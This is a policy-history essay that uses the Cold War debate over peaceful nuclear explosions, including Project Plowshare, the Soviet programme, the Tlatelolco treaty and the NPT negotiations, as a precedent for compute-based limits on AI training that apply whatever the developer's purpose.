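# The ban on peaceful nuclear explosions as a precedent for limiting AI training whatever its purpose

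## Peaceful nuclear explosions and rules that ignore purpose

A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off for a declared civilian purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from rock. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran PNE programmes during the Cold War, and governments argued for about forty years over whether treaties limiting weapon tests should allow them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. Since 2023, governments have begun to write rules for training artificial intelligence based on the amount of computation used, which raises the similar question of whether a limit on the largest training runs should depend on how the developer intends to use the result. Governments tried both approaches with nuclear explosions, making some rules that depended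 on purpose and others that did not.

The civilian proposals were serious engineering. In 1963, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, an industry body's survey of the subject, California's highways division and the Santa Fe Railway studied how to cut a 3.4 km passage through the Bristol Mountains, wide enough for an interstate highway and a new rail line. The plan required about 22 nuclear explosions of 20 to 200 kilotons each, 1,730 kilotons in all. Even the smallest would have been larger than the explosion that destroyed Hiroshima, which released about 15 kilotons. Nobody fired the charges, but the plan shows why the subject was difficult from the start. Cutting a route for a road and railway this way required explosives that could each have levelled a city.

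### How a nuclear device explodes

A nuclear explosive device is any device that releases nuclear energy in an explosion, whether or not it was built as a weapon. All the devices that states have exploded so far start with fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a fissile atom (in practice uranium-235 or plutonium-239), the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. If, on average, more than one neutron from each split nucleus splits another, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows.

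A fission chain reaction grows very fast. Suppose for simplicity that each fission causes exactly two more. After *n* generations a single fission has become 2ⁿ, and after 80 generations the running total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of fissions in the Hiroshima explosion. A generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. Half of the energy is released in the last generation and more than 99 per cent in the last seven. By then the material is so hot that it is flying apart, and as it spreads, more neutrons escape without causing fission and the reaction dies. The designer's main problem is to bring the material together quickly and hold it there long enough for those last few generations. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) defines a fission device as "a supercritical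 assembly of fissile material that disassembles explosively".

Nuclear explosives can use fusion, the joining of light atoms, in two ways. In a boosted device, a fission explosion heats a small amount of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until they fuse. The fusion adds little energy directly, but it releases extra neutrons that split more of the fissile material before it scatters. A thermonuclear device has two stages. Energy from the primary, a fission or boosted explosion, crushes a separate secondary, which then releases energy by both fusion and fission.

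The yield of an explosion is the total energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of the chemical explosive TNT, and the complete fission of less than 60 grams of uranium or plutonium releases about that much. The Nagasaki bomb yielded 21 kilotons, and the first American two-stage device, tested in 1952, yielded about 10,000 kilotons.

The chain reaction works the same way whatever the explosion is for. Designers can adjust the mix of effects to suit a purpose. A neutron bomb gives off more high-energy neutrons in order to kill people, while someone excavating wants as little fission as possible, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms end up in the crater and the air. But a device that suits one purpose somewhat better will still serve the other.

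### From device to weapon

Still, a device that explodes is not necessarily a weapon that an army can use. The 1952 device filled a building and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fusion fuel liquid, so no aircraft could have dropped it. The National Research Council makes this distinction when it calls a warhead or bomb a nuclear explosive device that has been "weaponized for delivery".

*Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the American stockpile, shows what that work involves by listing a weapon's parts. Besides its nuclear parts, a weapon has a casing, arming devices that make it ready, fuzing devices that determine when it goes off, firing devices that set it off, safing and security devices that prevent an accidental or unauthorised explosion, power sources, and interface systems that connect it to the missile or aircraft that carries it. It also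 needs a submarine with its missiles, a land-based missile or a bomber to carry it.

A civilian charge for digging a road cutting needs only some of these parts. Like a weapon, it needs high explosives, detonators, a power supply and a way to fire it on command, and it must not go off in transit. It also has to fit down a drilled shaft, which pushes its designer towards a compact and rugged device, much as a bomb bay would. Delivery separates weapons from civilian charges less clearly than it seems to, because the American stockpile once held atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges that soldiers would have carried to a bridge or a mountain pass and set off in place. Those munitions needed equipment very similar to that of a charge for moving earth.

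American law defines a nuclear weapon by its purpose, whereas the engineer's definition depends on what has been added to the device. The legal definition, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon* entry, excludes any means of transporting or propelling the device that can be separated from it. What remains is a nuclear weapon if its "principal purpose" is use as a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device, or the development of one. Under this wording, the unwieldy apparatus of 1952 was a weapon because its builders wanted it for weapon development. A device in a shaft under the Bristol Mountains would not have been one, even though it would have been much easier to handle.

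### Two kinds of rule

That difference appears in every treaty in this history. A purpose-based rule makes the same activity lawful or unlawful depending on its intended use. Many countries tax diesel more lightly for farm machinery than for cars, although the fuel is the same. A farmer can legally put the lightly taxed diesel in a tractor but breaks the law by putting it in the family car.

A purpose-blind rule permits or forbids an activity based on what is physically done, regardless of why. For example, a driver going 140 km/h has broken an ordinary speed limit whether they were rushing to a sick relative or driving fast for fun.

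Neither kind of rule is better in general. A purpose-based rule lets the useful activity go on, but somebody has to be able to tell the purpose. Tax authorities solve this problem for diesel by dyeing the lower-taxed fuel, so an inspector who finds dyed fuel in a car's tank doesn't need to know what the driver intended. Much of the nuclear argument before 1996 was a search for a similar way to tell peaceful explosions from military ones, whether a feature of the device, an inspector at the site or a foreign supplier who kept control of the explosive throughout. A rule that ignores purpose only requires someone to detect the activity, but it stops harmless and useful activity along with the harmful. How much is lost depends on how much the useful activity was worth.

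Many rules ignore purpose in general but make exceptions for particular purposes. Speed limits, for example, usually exempt ambulances, which is manageable because ambulances are easy to recognise. A ban on nuclear tests that permitted peaceful explosions would have had the same structure. Its success would have depended on whether anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test.

### Four meanings of "indistinguishable"

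Critics of peaceful nuclear explosions often said that these explosions were indistinguishable from weapon tests. "Indistinguishable" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The same device can serve both peaceful and military uses, according to the political scientist Michael Barletta. In *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, Barletta (2001) calls the devices that some states considered under a civilian label the "functional equivalent" of atomic weapons, and says that the military interest of something that fits in an aircraft and can level a city is obvious. Since a bare device still needs fuzing and a carrier, the claim is strongest for states that already have aircraft or missiles to spare and weaker for others.

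A separate claim is that a country can learn how to do the military activity by doing the peaceful one, even if the two involve quite different objects. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, but a country that runs reactors trains people and acquires materials that would shorten the path to a weapon. A country learns more directly from explosions, because firing a device shows whether the design works, even if the purpose was to clear rock for a highway. How much it learns depends on its experience, since a first explosion teaches a great deal and one more of a familiar design, after hundreds of tests, adds little.

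The observer test concerns what an outsider can see. A 2010 American intelligence estimate on monitoring a test ban, whose terms the National Research Council reproduces, divides the work into steps. Detection means establishing that something happened at a given place. Identification means establishing that it was an explosion, and characterisation that the explosion was nuclear, which takes radioactive debris or a distinctive signal picked up by satellite. Attribution means determining which state or other actor was responsible. No step covers the explosion's purpose, but this is weak evidence that outsiders cannot determine it, since the analysts were watching for breaches of a ban under which purpose makes no difference. An observer who is allowed closer can also learn more. If 22 charges are set in a row through a mountain, they are plainly meant to make a cutting, though the observer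 cannot tell from the row whether one of them was also a test of a new design.

An early case shows how little a nuclear explosion reveals about its purpose. The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device in August 1949, using a design that was essentially a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. According to a paper in the records of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Soviet press reported the explosion as an experiment in civil engineering. Foreign governments could detect the debris and conclude that the explosion was nuclear, but they could not determine its purpose from the debris. They disbelieved the Soviet label because of what they knew about the Soviet Union.

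Finally, "indistinguishable" can mean that nobody can check a declared intention or be sure it will last. A government may lie about its purpose, or it may tell the truth and change its mind five years later, when it still has the device and the people who built it. Barletta, drawing on declassified documents and interviews with Brazilian, Indian and American officials, found a third problem. In Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa, the idea of a peaceful explosive held together coalitions in which supporters and opponents of the bomb worked on the same technology with different understandings of what the work was for. Such a programme has no single intention for a government to declare or an inspector to verify.

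Keeping these claims apart matters because they call for different remedies. If the only problem is that outsiders cannot see well enough, inspectors at the site may solve it. If the problem is that intentions change, another state or an international body could keep the device until it goes off. Neither arrangement does much about what a state learns by designing and firing the device, because the state gains militarily even when its purpose is sincere and everybody knows it. The sections on nuclear history apply the four tests to explosions, and the sections after them apply the same tests to AI training.

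### What a frontier training run is

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, computer code, images and other data, and assembles tens of thousands of specialised chips or more in one or several data centres. The model starts as a very large set of random numbers. During training, it repeatedly predicts what comes next in a passage from the data, and a procedure shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After weeks or months of this, the model can write, program, translate and reason about a very wide range of subjects. The developer then trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Customers adapt it again with instructions, their own data and software that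 the model can operate, so a hospital, a bank and a defence ministry may all be using versions of one model. Regulators describe the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount above which a legal duty or a ban applies.

### The treaties in order

- **1963.** The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and leaves room for explosions underground.
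- **1968.** The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opens for signature, and enters into force in 1970. It promises states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful explosions, at a price that, as a United Nations report of 1969 restates the terms, leaves out the cost of research and development.
- **1974.** On 3 July, some weeks after India explodes a device that it calls peaceful, the United States and the Soviet Union sign a treaty limiting the size of their underground weapon tests.
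- **1976.** On 28 May the same two governments sign a companion treaty on underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee takes up both together in hearings the following year.
- **1996.** The CTBT opens for signature. It has not yet entered into force.

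## The American and Soviet programmes, 1957 to 1988

The benefits lost by banning peaceful nuclear explosions depend on what the explosions could do and whether cheaper or cleaner methods could have done the same. Between 1961 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union set off about 150 of them to find out. The American government published most of its yields, costs and radiation readings. The Soviet programme was secret, so Milo Nordyke's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (1998), a detailed history, relies largely on figures that the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy released afterwards. That ministry inherited the organisation that had built the explosives, so its reassurances about leaks deserve some caution. Nordyke worked at Livermore, the Californian weapons laboratory where the American effort began, and thinks several uses were worthwhile.

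### Project Plowshare

The idea of peaceful nuclear explosions came from weapons designers. In November 1956 Herbert York, Livermore's director, proposed a secret conference on using nuclear explosions to produce power, dig and make isotopes. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the weapons programme and civilian nuclear research, approved a programme in June 1957 and called it Plowshare, after the biblical line about beating swords into ploughshares. That September a 1.7-kiloton weapons test in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa was the first American nuclear explosion contained underground. The rock behaved much as the scientists had predicted, which gave them confidence in the rest of their plans.

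Much of the appeal was price. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the AEC projected in 1964 that it would charge industry $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive, or $35 per ton of TNT equivalent, and $600,000 for a two-megaton one, or 30 cents per ton. Because larger explosives cost far less per ton, the savings promised to be greatest where engineers had the most earth to move.

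Between December 1961 and May 1973 the United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests with 35 devices, since three tests used several devices at once. Only 12 were experiments with a civilian use or with an explosion's effects on rock, while the other 15 were for developing explosives or ways of placing them in the ground. The first test, Gnome, took place in a New Mexico salt bed. The AEC invited observers from every member of the United Nations, and a cloud of radioactive gas leaked from the tunnel shortly after the explosion.

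Digging came first because it looked cheapest and simplest. In the Sedan test on 6 July 1962, a 104-kiloton charge buried 194 metres deep in loose desert sediment left a crater 390 metres across and almost 100 metres deep. To make the kind of trench a canal needs, engineers in 1968 fired a row of five charges at once, each of about a kiloton and spaced 46 metres apart. The craters merged into a ditch 261 metres long, 77 metres wide and 20 metres deep.

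The United States never dug anything usable with nuclear explosives. Project Chariot, a plan for a harbour on Alaska's north-west coast, would have taken one 200-kiloton explosion and four of 20 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) dropped it after several years of environmental studies. The most ambitious plan was a sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal, which a presidential commission studied from 1965. In its final report, in December 1970, the commission was confident that nuclear explosives would someday move earth on a massive scale, but it advised the government not to count on them in deciding canal policy. The 1963 test ban treaty was also an obstacle, because it forbids explosions whose debris crosses a border. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, had told the Senate that nobody could blast such a canal through a small country without renegotiating the treaty. *Summary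 of U. S. PNE experience*, a technical review, concludes that Plowshare, the US programme, never showed large-scale excavation to be technically or economically feasible.

Gas companies took more interest. Some natural gas sits in rock so tight that it hardly flows towards a well. A nuclear explosion deep in such rock melts out a cavity whose roof falls in, leaving a tall chimney of rubble surrounded by cracks. Gas drains into the chimney from far more rock than an ordinary well can reach. At Gasbuggy, in New Mexico, the chimney was about 100 metres high and 50 metres across. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports a six- to eightfold increase in production there. Nordyke reports significant gains over nearby conventional wells at all three gas sites. At Rio Blanco, however, where engineers stacked three charges in one hole to open a thick formation, the chimneys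 did not join as planned.

The gas that came up the well was radioactive. Most of the fragments of split atoms stay in the melted rock, but tritium is a form of hydrogen, so it can replace ordinary hydrogen in methane and rise with the gas.

| Test | Date | Yield | Initial tritium in the gas (microcuries per litre) | Yearly dose from cooking with it undiluted (millirem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy | 10 December 1967 | 29 kilotons | 0.7 | about 90 |
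| Rulison | 10 September 1969 | 40 kilotons | 0.175 | about 23 |
| Rio Blanco | 17 May 1973 | 3 × 33 kilotons | 0.028 | about 4 |

Nordyke cites an estimate that someone cooking in an unvented kitchen with gas at 0.01 microcuries per litre would receive 1.3 millirem a year, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of natural background radiation. The doses in the table are scaled up from that estimate. Undiluted Gasbuggy gas would therefore have added substantially to a household's exposure, while Rio Blanco gas would have added very little.

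### What the Soviet explosions achieved

Soviet officials at first attacked the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions. In September 1958 Vasily Emelyanov, who led the Soviet delegation to an atomic energy conference in Geneva, called them a cover for evading a halt to bomb tests. By 1965 the Soviet Union had its own programme, "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", led by a chief weapons designer.

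The first Soviet explosion, on 15 January 1965, was close to Sedan in size. Engineers buried a 140-kiloton device under the dry bed of the Chagan river in Kazakhstan so that the raised lip of the crater would dam the spring flood. The crater filled with 6.4 million cubic metres of water, and another 10 million collected behind the lip. Cattle were still drinking from the reservoirs in the 1990s. But about a fifth of the radioactive products escaped into the air, and Japan and the United States detected them. American officials took the explosion for a weapons test that had leaked by accident and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that the explosion had been deep underground and that very little debris had escaped. Soviet planners saw a need for more than 50 such reservoirs but never built another for use.

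Nordyke counts 122 explosions, using 128 devices, between Chagan and September 1988. Other lists have 124. Some Russian seismologists include an event of 19 July 1982 that the ministry's lists omit. The rest of the difference probably comes from borderline shots and different ways of counting charges fired together. Totals above 150 also include the weapons laboratories' tests to develop special explosives. Nordyke counts 40 of these separately.

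Civilian ministries sponsored about four-fifths of the 122 Soviet explosions. Geologists used the largest group, 39 explosions, to map the Earth's crust and upper mantle. They set off three or four charges, mostly under 10 kilotons, along a line up to 4,000 kilometres long, and recorded the shock waves on hundreds of seismometers. Waves travel at different speeds through different rock, so their arrival times show where the layers lie. The nuclear charges revealed structure 200 to 300 kilometres down, whereas chemical explosives had reached 30 to 40 kilometres. The sponsoring ministry credits the data with confirming about twenty gas and condensate deposits in Siberia. The claim is hard to check, and gas lies in the top few kilometres of rock, well within reach of chemical charges. Nordyke expects the data to matter mainly to the science of the deep Earth.

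The most striking successes were in putting out burning gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, and for almost three years it leaked more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a large city. After attempts to cap it at the surface failed, engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed within about 35 metres of the well deep underground. On 30 September 1966 they exploded a 30-kiloton nuclear device in the hole. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. The method worked at three more wells between 1968 and 1972 but failed at a fifth in 1981, perhaps because the engineers did not know the well's exact path underground. Nordyke thinks techniques available in the United States might have closed the wells without a nuclear explosion.

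Another 25 explosions made caverns in salt for storing gas condensate, a liquid that in some fields contains enough hydrogen sulphide to corrode ordinary tanks. The caverns near Orenburg went into industrial use in 1974. The ministry says the caverns at Astrakhan allowed a new gas field to start production significantly earlier than conventional storage would have. But empty caverns at Astrakhan began to close under the pressure of the surrounding salt, losing as much as 40 per cent of their volume, and cracks let water in. Water flooded six of the 23 caverns at the three main sites. Water dissolves the solidified salt that holds most of the radioactive residue, and can carry that residue into anything stored in the caverns or up to the surface.

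Results with oil and gas varied just as widely. At one Siberian field, a 15-kiloton explosion in 1976 increased a nearby exploratory hole's flow from at most 5,000 cubic metres a day to over 100,000. The project went on to use several more explosions, and the ministry valued the whole of it at 100 million roubles. At the Osinskii oil field near Perm, two explosions in 1969 raised output by half or more, but by 1978 radioactive caesium and strontium had begun to appear in nearby wells. According to a Russian academician, the contamination spread to some 65 production wells over the next ten years. The ministry confirms that refineries in the region will not accept the oil.

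One of the less prominent experiments may have been among the most useful. In 1973 an explosion shattered rock two kilometres below Bashkiria, and between 1976 and 1993 a soda factory pumped 23 million cubic metres of waste into the broken zone. The waste contained so many solids that it would soon have clogged an ordinary disposal well. Nordyke finds it curious that the Soviet Union fired only one more shot of this kind.

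Digging with nuclear explosives went as badly in the Soviet Union as it had in America. Planners wanted a canal to carry water from the north-flowing Pechora river south to the shrinking Caspian Sea, and proposed digging its middle 65 kilometres with several hundred explosives. They tested the method with three 15-kiloton charges in a row. Bunk's *How a Soviet A-Bomb Test Led the U.S. Into Climate Science* dates the test to 23 March 1971. The wet banks slumped, leaving a trench 700 metres long but only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested.

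### Redesigning the explosive

From the beginning, the AEC recognised that an explosive for industry would closely resemble a weapon. It could not declassify the designs, so it decided to run the whole programme at the Secret level. Designers then adapted the explosives to civilian work in three ways, each of which drew on weapon-design skills.

To limit fallout from excavation, designers wanted nearly all the energy to come from fusion. They had to ignite the fusion stage with a very small fission explosion and leave out the uranium that often adds to the yield of a thermonuclear weapon's second stage. At Chagan, the fission trigger produced about 5 to 7 of the 140 kilotons. The Russian ministry says its designers reduced the fission part of an excavation charge to about 0.3 kilotons in the 1970s. The AEC conducted nine tests on the same problem between 1963 and 1970. Its final design would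 have released fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion.

The main problem in a gas well is tritium, which the usual fusion fuels leave behind. American designers produced an explosive that left less than 0.2 grams of it. They also made the device less than 20 centimetres wide, because drilling a wide hole several kilometres deep is expensive. A Soviet device for closing gas wells was 24 centimetres wide and about three metres long, and could withstand high pressure and temperatures above 100°C.

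Some of this had little military use. Armies had no need to limit the tritium that gets into cooking gas, and a three-metre tube is an awkward shape for a warhead. But getting a large fusion explosion from a small trigger is a central problem in thermonuclear weapons, and solving it can make them smaller or help designers build a neutron bomb. A narrow, rugged case also suits shells and missiles. Nordyke, though sympathetic to the civilian uses, accepts that learning to build better peaceful devices would contribute directly to better weapons. He adds that a state could learn from an explosion without instruments at the site. The yield, or a laboratory analysis of microscopic debris, could confirm that a new idea had worked, but only to the people who had designed the device.

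The stated purpose of some Soviet explosions is doubtful. Thirteen of the 122 are listed as heavy-element production, in which neutrons from an explosion turn uranium or thorium into other elements. Six were tiny shots in a water-filled cavern at Azgir, near the Caspian, and are consistent with that purpose. The other seven, also at Azgir, ranged from 9 to 103 kilotons, and in four cases engineers fired two or three devices together in one hole. The ministry has never explained these seven. Nordyke had their yields, depths and dates but could not determine their purpose. He suggests that they may have been weapons tests moved from the usual site, or weapons tests that also made caverns for industry.

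### The case for continuing

Supporters could fairly say that the engineers were getting better when the work stopped. The tritium in gas from the American experiments fell by a factor of 25 in under six years, and planners projected that commercial use would expose the public to less than 1 per cent of background radiation. Nordyke judges that the benefits of seismic sounding and oil stimulation outweighed the costs, with little risk to the public. An early Soviet estimate found that nuclear excavation would cut the cost of the Pechora canal to between a third and a half of the conventional figure. At Urtabulak, an explosion took seconds to put out a gas-well fire that had resisted other methods for three years.

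However, the low doses depended on explosions staying contained and wells staying clean, and neither was assured. In 1978 the plug failed on a seismic shot in Siberian permafrost, and the wind carried radioactivity 150 kilometres over empty forest and tundra. Radioactive gas escaped at 26 Soviet sites in all, mostly while crews were reopening or using the cavities. The technology also had to be used widely to be worthwhile. Making a difference to American gas supplies would have required explosions in hundreds of wells over several decades. James Schlesinger, who took over the AEC in 1971, saw the basic difficulty: the more useful peaceful explosions became, the more communities would have a buried source of radioactivity nearby.

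### Why the programmes ended

Plowshare ended even though peaceful explosions had not been banned. The gas experiments had cost about $82 million by 1974, and the U.S. Department of Energy estimates that 25 years of gas sales could have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of that. A mature industry might still have made money, since experiments rarely pay for themselves, but companies were unwilling to take the risk. The government had at first asked industrial partners to pay half the field costs of an experiment. After Gasbuggy it asked for 90 per cent, and their interest fell sharply. Meanwhile, engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid and leaves no tritium in the gas.

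Public opposition also hardened. Colorado residents objected to plans to burn off radioactive gas at Rulison. A federal judge ruled in 1970 that the burning posed no threat to health, but people did not want a radioactive product in their kitchens, however small the dose. The Department dates the end of the programme to June 1975, while Nordyke dates its formal termination to 1977. Either way, American firms had lost interest about two decades before the CTBT.

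The Soviet programme was still active when the government ended it for political reasons. The canal project had ended by the mid-1980s, after scientists and officials turned against diverting northern rivers, but seismic and oil explosions continued until 1987 and 1988. Secrecy had limited public opposition. In 1979 engineers exploded a 0.3-kiloton device in a Ukrainian coal mine to try to prevent bursts of gas and rock, without telling local residents. When censorship eased in the late 1980s, newspapers began to publish lists of the sites, and readers were ready to believe the worst. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1989 moratorium on nuclear testing also covered peaceful explosions. The programme left Russia with more than 100 sites where, Nordyke writes, the authorities will have to restrict and monitor activity forever.

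Some of the designers tried to carry on. In 1991 news reports described an offer by Chetek, a private company with close ties to the Arzamas weapons laboratory, to destroy Russia's chemical weapons by packing them around nuclear explosives in tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It said one or two blasts of 150 kilotons each could dispose of the whole stockpile of about 50,000 tons. Chetek asked to demonstrate the method on 20 tons in the spring of 1992, but apparently could not persuade Boris Yeltsin's government to suspend the moratorium. The company seems to have disappeared by the end of 1993.

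## The bargain of 1965 to 1970

Governments had to decide who could own nuclear explosives for civilian work before anyone knew how useful the explosives would be. In 1965 a group of Latin American governments was drafting a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Panama and Nicaragua, both of which were interested in new canals between the Atlantic and the Pacific, asked for a clause that would allow peaceful explosions. Neither was likely to build a nuclear device soon, but the argument they started was soon running in parallel with the one in Geneva over the NPT. By the end of 1967, more than six years before India's explosion, diplomats had set out most of the arguments for and against a rule that applies regardless of purpose.

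### Defining a weapon in Latin America

The Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons is named after Tlatelolco, the district of Mexico City where governments signed it in February 1967. Its drafters first defined a nuclear weapon as a device that could release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and was intended for military use.

The drafters later removed the second part. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who had chaired the negotiations, explained why to a meeting of delegates from non-aligned countries, those outside the two Cold War alliances. He said that a government might hold 100 devices while denying any warlike intention. V. C. Trivedi, India's ambassador, was there and reported this to his government in *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi on Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* (Trivedi, 1967).

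The example works even if the country is telling the truth. Under the first draft, its hundred devices would have been lawful until a new government, or the existing one out of fear, decided to treat them as weapons. The neighbours would have had no warning, because the devices themselves would not have changed.

So the drafters looked for a physical definition. They considered covering any device with all the characteristics of a nuclear weapon, or any device with certain ones. Someone pointed out that peaceful explosives share some of those characteristics. A short list would therefore have covered every peaceful explosive, while a complete list would have excluded a bomb with one part missing. The final Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has "a group of characteristics" appropriate for war, but it does not list the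 characteristics or specify how many.

Article 18 lets the parties carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, or work with outside states to do so. They must give notice of the device, its source, its expected force and the purpose of the explosion, and must let international staff watch. They must also comply with the rest of the treaty, in particular Article 1, which bans nuclear weapons, and Article 5, which defines them.

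States read this in two ways. Mexico held that every nuclear explosive then known could be used in war, so no party could make one until technology produced a kind that could not. Brazil held that Article 18 gave it the right to carry out peaceful explosions by its own means. Nicaragua took a similar view, stating when it signed that the prohibitions covered only warlike uses and that it remained free to move earth for canals, irrigation works and power stations.

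The wording partly supports each side. Article 18 mentions devices similar to those in weapons, which is odd if Article 5 rules out every explosive, unless the drafters were thinking only of devices that a nuclear power would bring in. But if a peaceful purpose were enough, the reference back to Articles 1 and 5 would have no effect, and one article would have restored the test of intention that another had removed. The drafting history therefore favours Mexico, though not decisively. Trivedi argued that the other signatories had accepted Nicaragua's understanding by accepting its signature. García Robles answered that the treaty allowed no reservations, so Nicaragua had merely made a statement. He also conceded that the two articles were a compromise that left some room for differing interpretations, and that in the end it was a matter of faith among Latin American countries.

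He sounded more certain in public on 21 March, when he spoke to the committee negotiating the NPT in Geneva. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1967), he said the new definition would make it impossible to test or manufacture nuclear weapons under the pretext of peaceful explosions. His earlier private remarks to the non-aligned delegates fit the text better.

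Trivedi had also raised a more practical objection. An editorial in the New York Herald Tribune had argued that a device must be "weaponized" before it can be used as a weapon, so one without a casing or fuzing might be merely peaceful. This would have put the legal line at the engineering work that turns a device into a weapon. Mexico's Jorge Castañeda replied at a meeting of the non-aligned group that November, recorded in the Wilson Center's *25th Meeting of Non-Aligned Group with Discussion on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1967). He described a peaceful explosive as a "canister" about three feet across and six feet long. It had a different shape and shell from a weapon and lacked some of a weapon's essential features, he said, but was still no different from a bomb. A Swedish colonel agreed, and pointed out that such canisters could serve as nuclear mines of the kind Turkey had just proposed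 to NATO. The mine is a good counterexample to the editorial's argument because, like the American demolition charges, it needs neither an aircraft nor a missile.

### The American case at Geneva

The Geneva committee, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, had members from both alliances and eight non-aligned countries. In 1965 the UN General Assembly gave it two instructions that turned out to conflict. The treaty was to have no loopholes, and it was to contain an acceptable balance of obligations between countries that had nuclear weapons and countries that did not. The first American and Soviet drafts covered only weapons, not peaceful explosives.

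On 9 August 1966, nearly eight years before India's test, Adrian Fisher of the United States asked the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament to close that gap. He said that any nuclear explosive built for peaceful purposes could be used as a weapon, either as it was or after easy changes. He called the technologies for making peaceful explosives and weapons "essentially indistinguishable". A state that developed nuclear explosives for any purpose would therefore acquire a nuclear weapons capability.

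Fisher then argued that the world could hardly accept such a state's programme as only peaceful. The projects that attracted the most interest were canals and dams, and American experience suggested that these required highly sophisticated thermonuclear devices. Fission explosives released too much radioactivity, and their fissile material was too expensive to use for moving earth. A country starting from nothing would have to spend enormous sums on scientists, materials and plant before it had a suitable device, and no economic return could justify that spending.

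This second argument is weaker than the first and is in tension with it, because if an observer can infer a government's purpose from its accounts, purpose is not so hard to tell. The inference is also unreliable. Governments pay for uneconomic technology out of pride or hope, and Fisher admitted that his own government had spent years on peaceful explosions and still had nothing both technically sound and economic to demonstrate. His cost figures also applied to digging and were much less relevant to freeing gas deep underground, where the rock holds most of the fission products. But Fisher did not need to know any government's motives, because if building the device gives a state the capability, it does so whatever the state wants the device for.

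Lord Chalfont, the British minister for disarmament, added a political argument in February 1967, recorded in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Eighty-Eighth Meeting* (1967). He said that a device able to shift a million tons of earth could just as easily destroy a city of a million people, and that it lacked only a means of delivery, which was easy to provide. He then asked the delegates to imagine two countries on bad terms, one of which prepares a peaceful explosion with entirely blameless motives. The other country's general staff would report that its rival had perfected a nuclear weapon, or was about to, and would urge the government to follow. The political results, he argued, would be exactly the same as if the first country had tested a bomb.

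The neighbour might believe the stated purpose of an explosion and still prepare for that purpose to change, so this argument holds whether or not outsiders can discover the purpose. Poland's delegate made the same point in June, saying that in disarmament "objective capability counts for more than subjective will". He added that all states would readily declare that their weapons were not for aggression, but nobody would accept such declarations as a substitute for destroying the weapons.

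But suspicion alone would justify banning a great deal. Generals also worry about the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and Chalfont wanted those to remain lawful. He based the distinction on physics, since reactors depend on controlled fission, while peaceful explosives, like bombs, depend on uncontrolled fission or on fission and fusion together. His proposal therefore treated all nuclear explosives alike, whatever their purpose, but left the rest of civilian nuclear energy alone.

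Chalfont also doubted that much would be lost by banning peaceful explosions. He said they would probably be hazardous, expensive and seldom useful, but he reminded the committee of the British Post Office man who said that England had so many messenger boys that it did not need the telephone.

### Sharing the explosion and keeping the device

William Foster, who led the United States delegation, told the committee on 21 March 1967 that a treaty allowing many countries to acquire peaceful explosives would have a loophole so large as to make it illusory. He proposed offering the explosions as a service, so that a country that wanted a harbour could still have one blasted without acquiring the explosive itself.

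Foster offered five principles. First, the nuclear-weapon states should make peaceful explosions available to others if these proved technically and economically feasible and the 1963 test ban permitted them. The supplier would carry out the detonation under international observation and keep the device in its custody and control. Second, a country could apply through an international body, perhaps the IAEA, in which states without nuclear weapons would take part. That body might consider feasibility, safety and which requests should come first, so that a supplier could not refuse a customer for unrelated political reasons. Third, the price would be as low as possible and exclude research and development. Fourth, all parties to the 1963 treaty would consult on any amendment to it that a project required. Fifth, the states without nuclear weapons would have a full say in working out the conditions.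 The Soviet delegate had already said that a non-proliferation treaty should not stop countries without nuclear weapons from using nuclear energy for economic development, and that a separate agreement should settle the details of explosions.

Supplier custody addresses the problem of the hundred devices, because a customer that never holds an explosive cannot turn it into a weapon after a change of government. The customer also learns how rock behaves in an explosion without learning how to build the device. But the service does not limit what the supplier learns from firing its own device, and the customer depends on a supplier for as long as it wants explosions.

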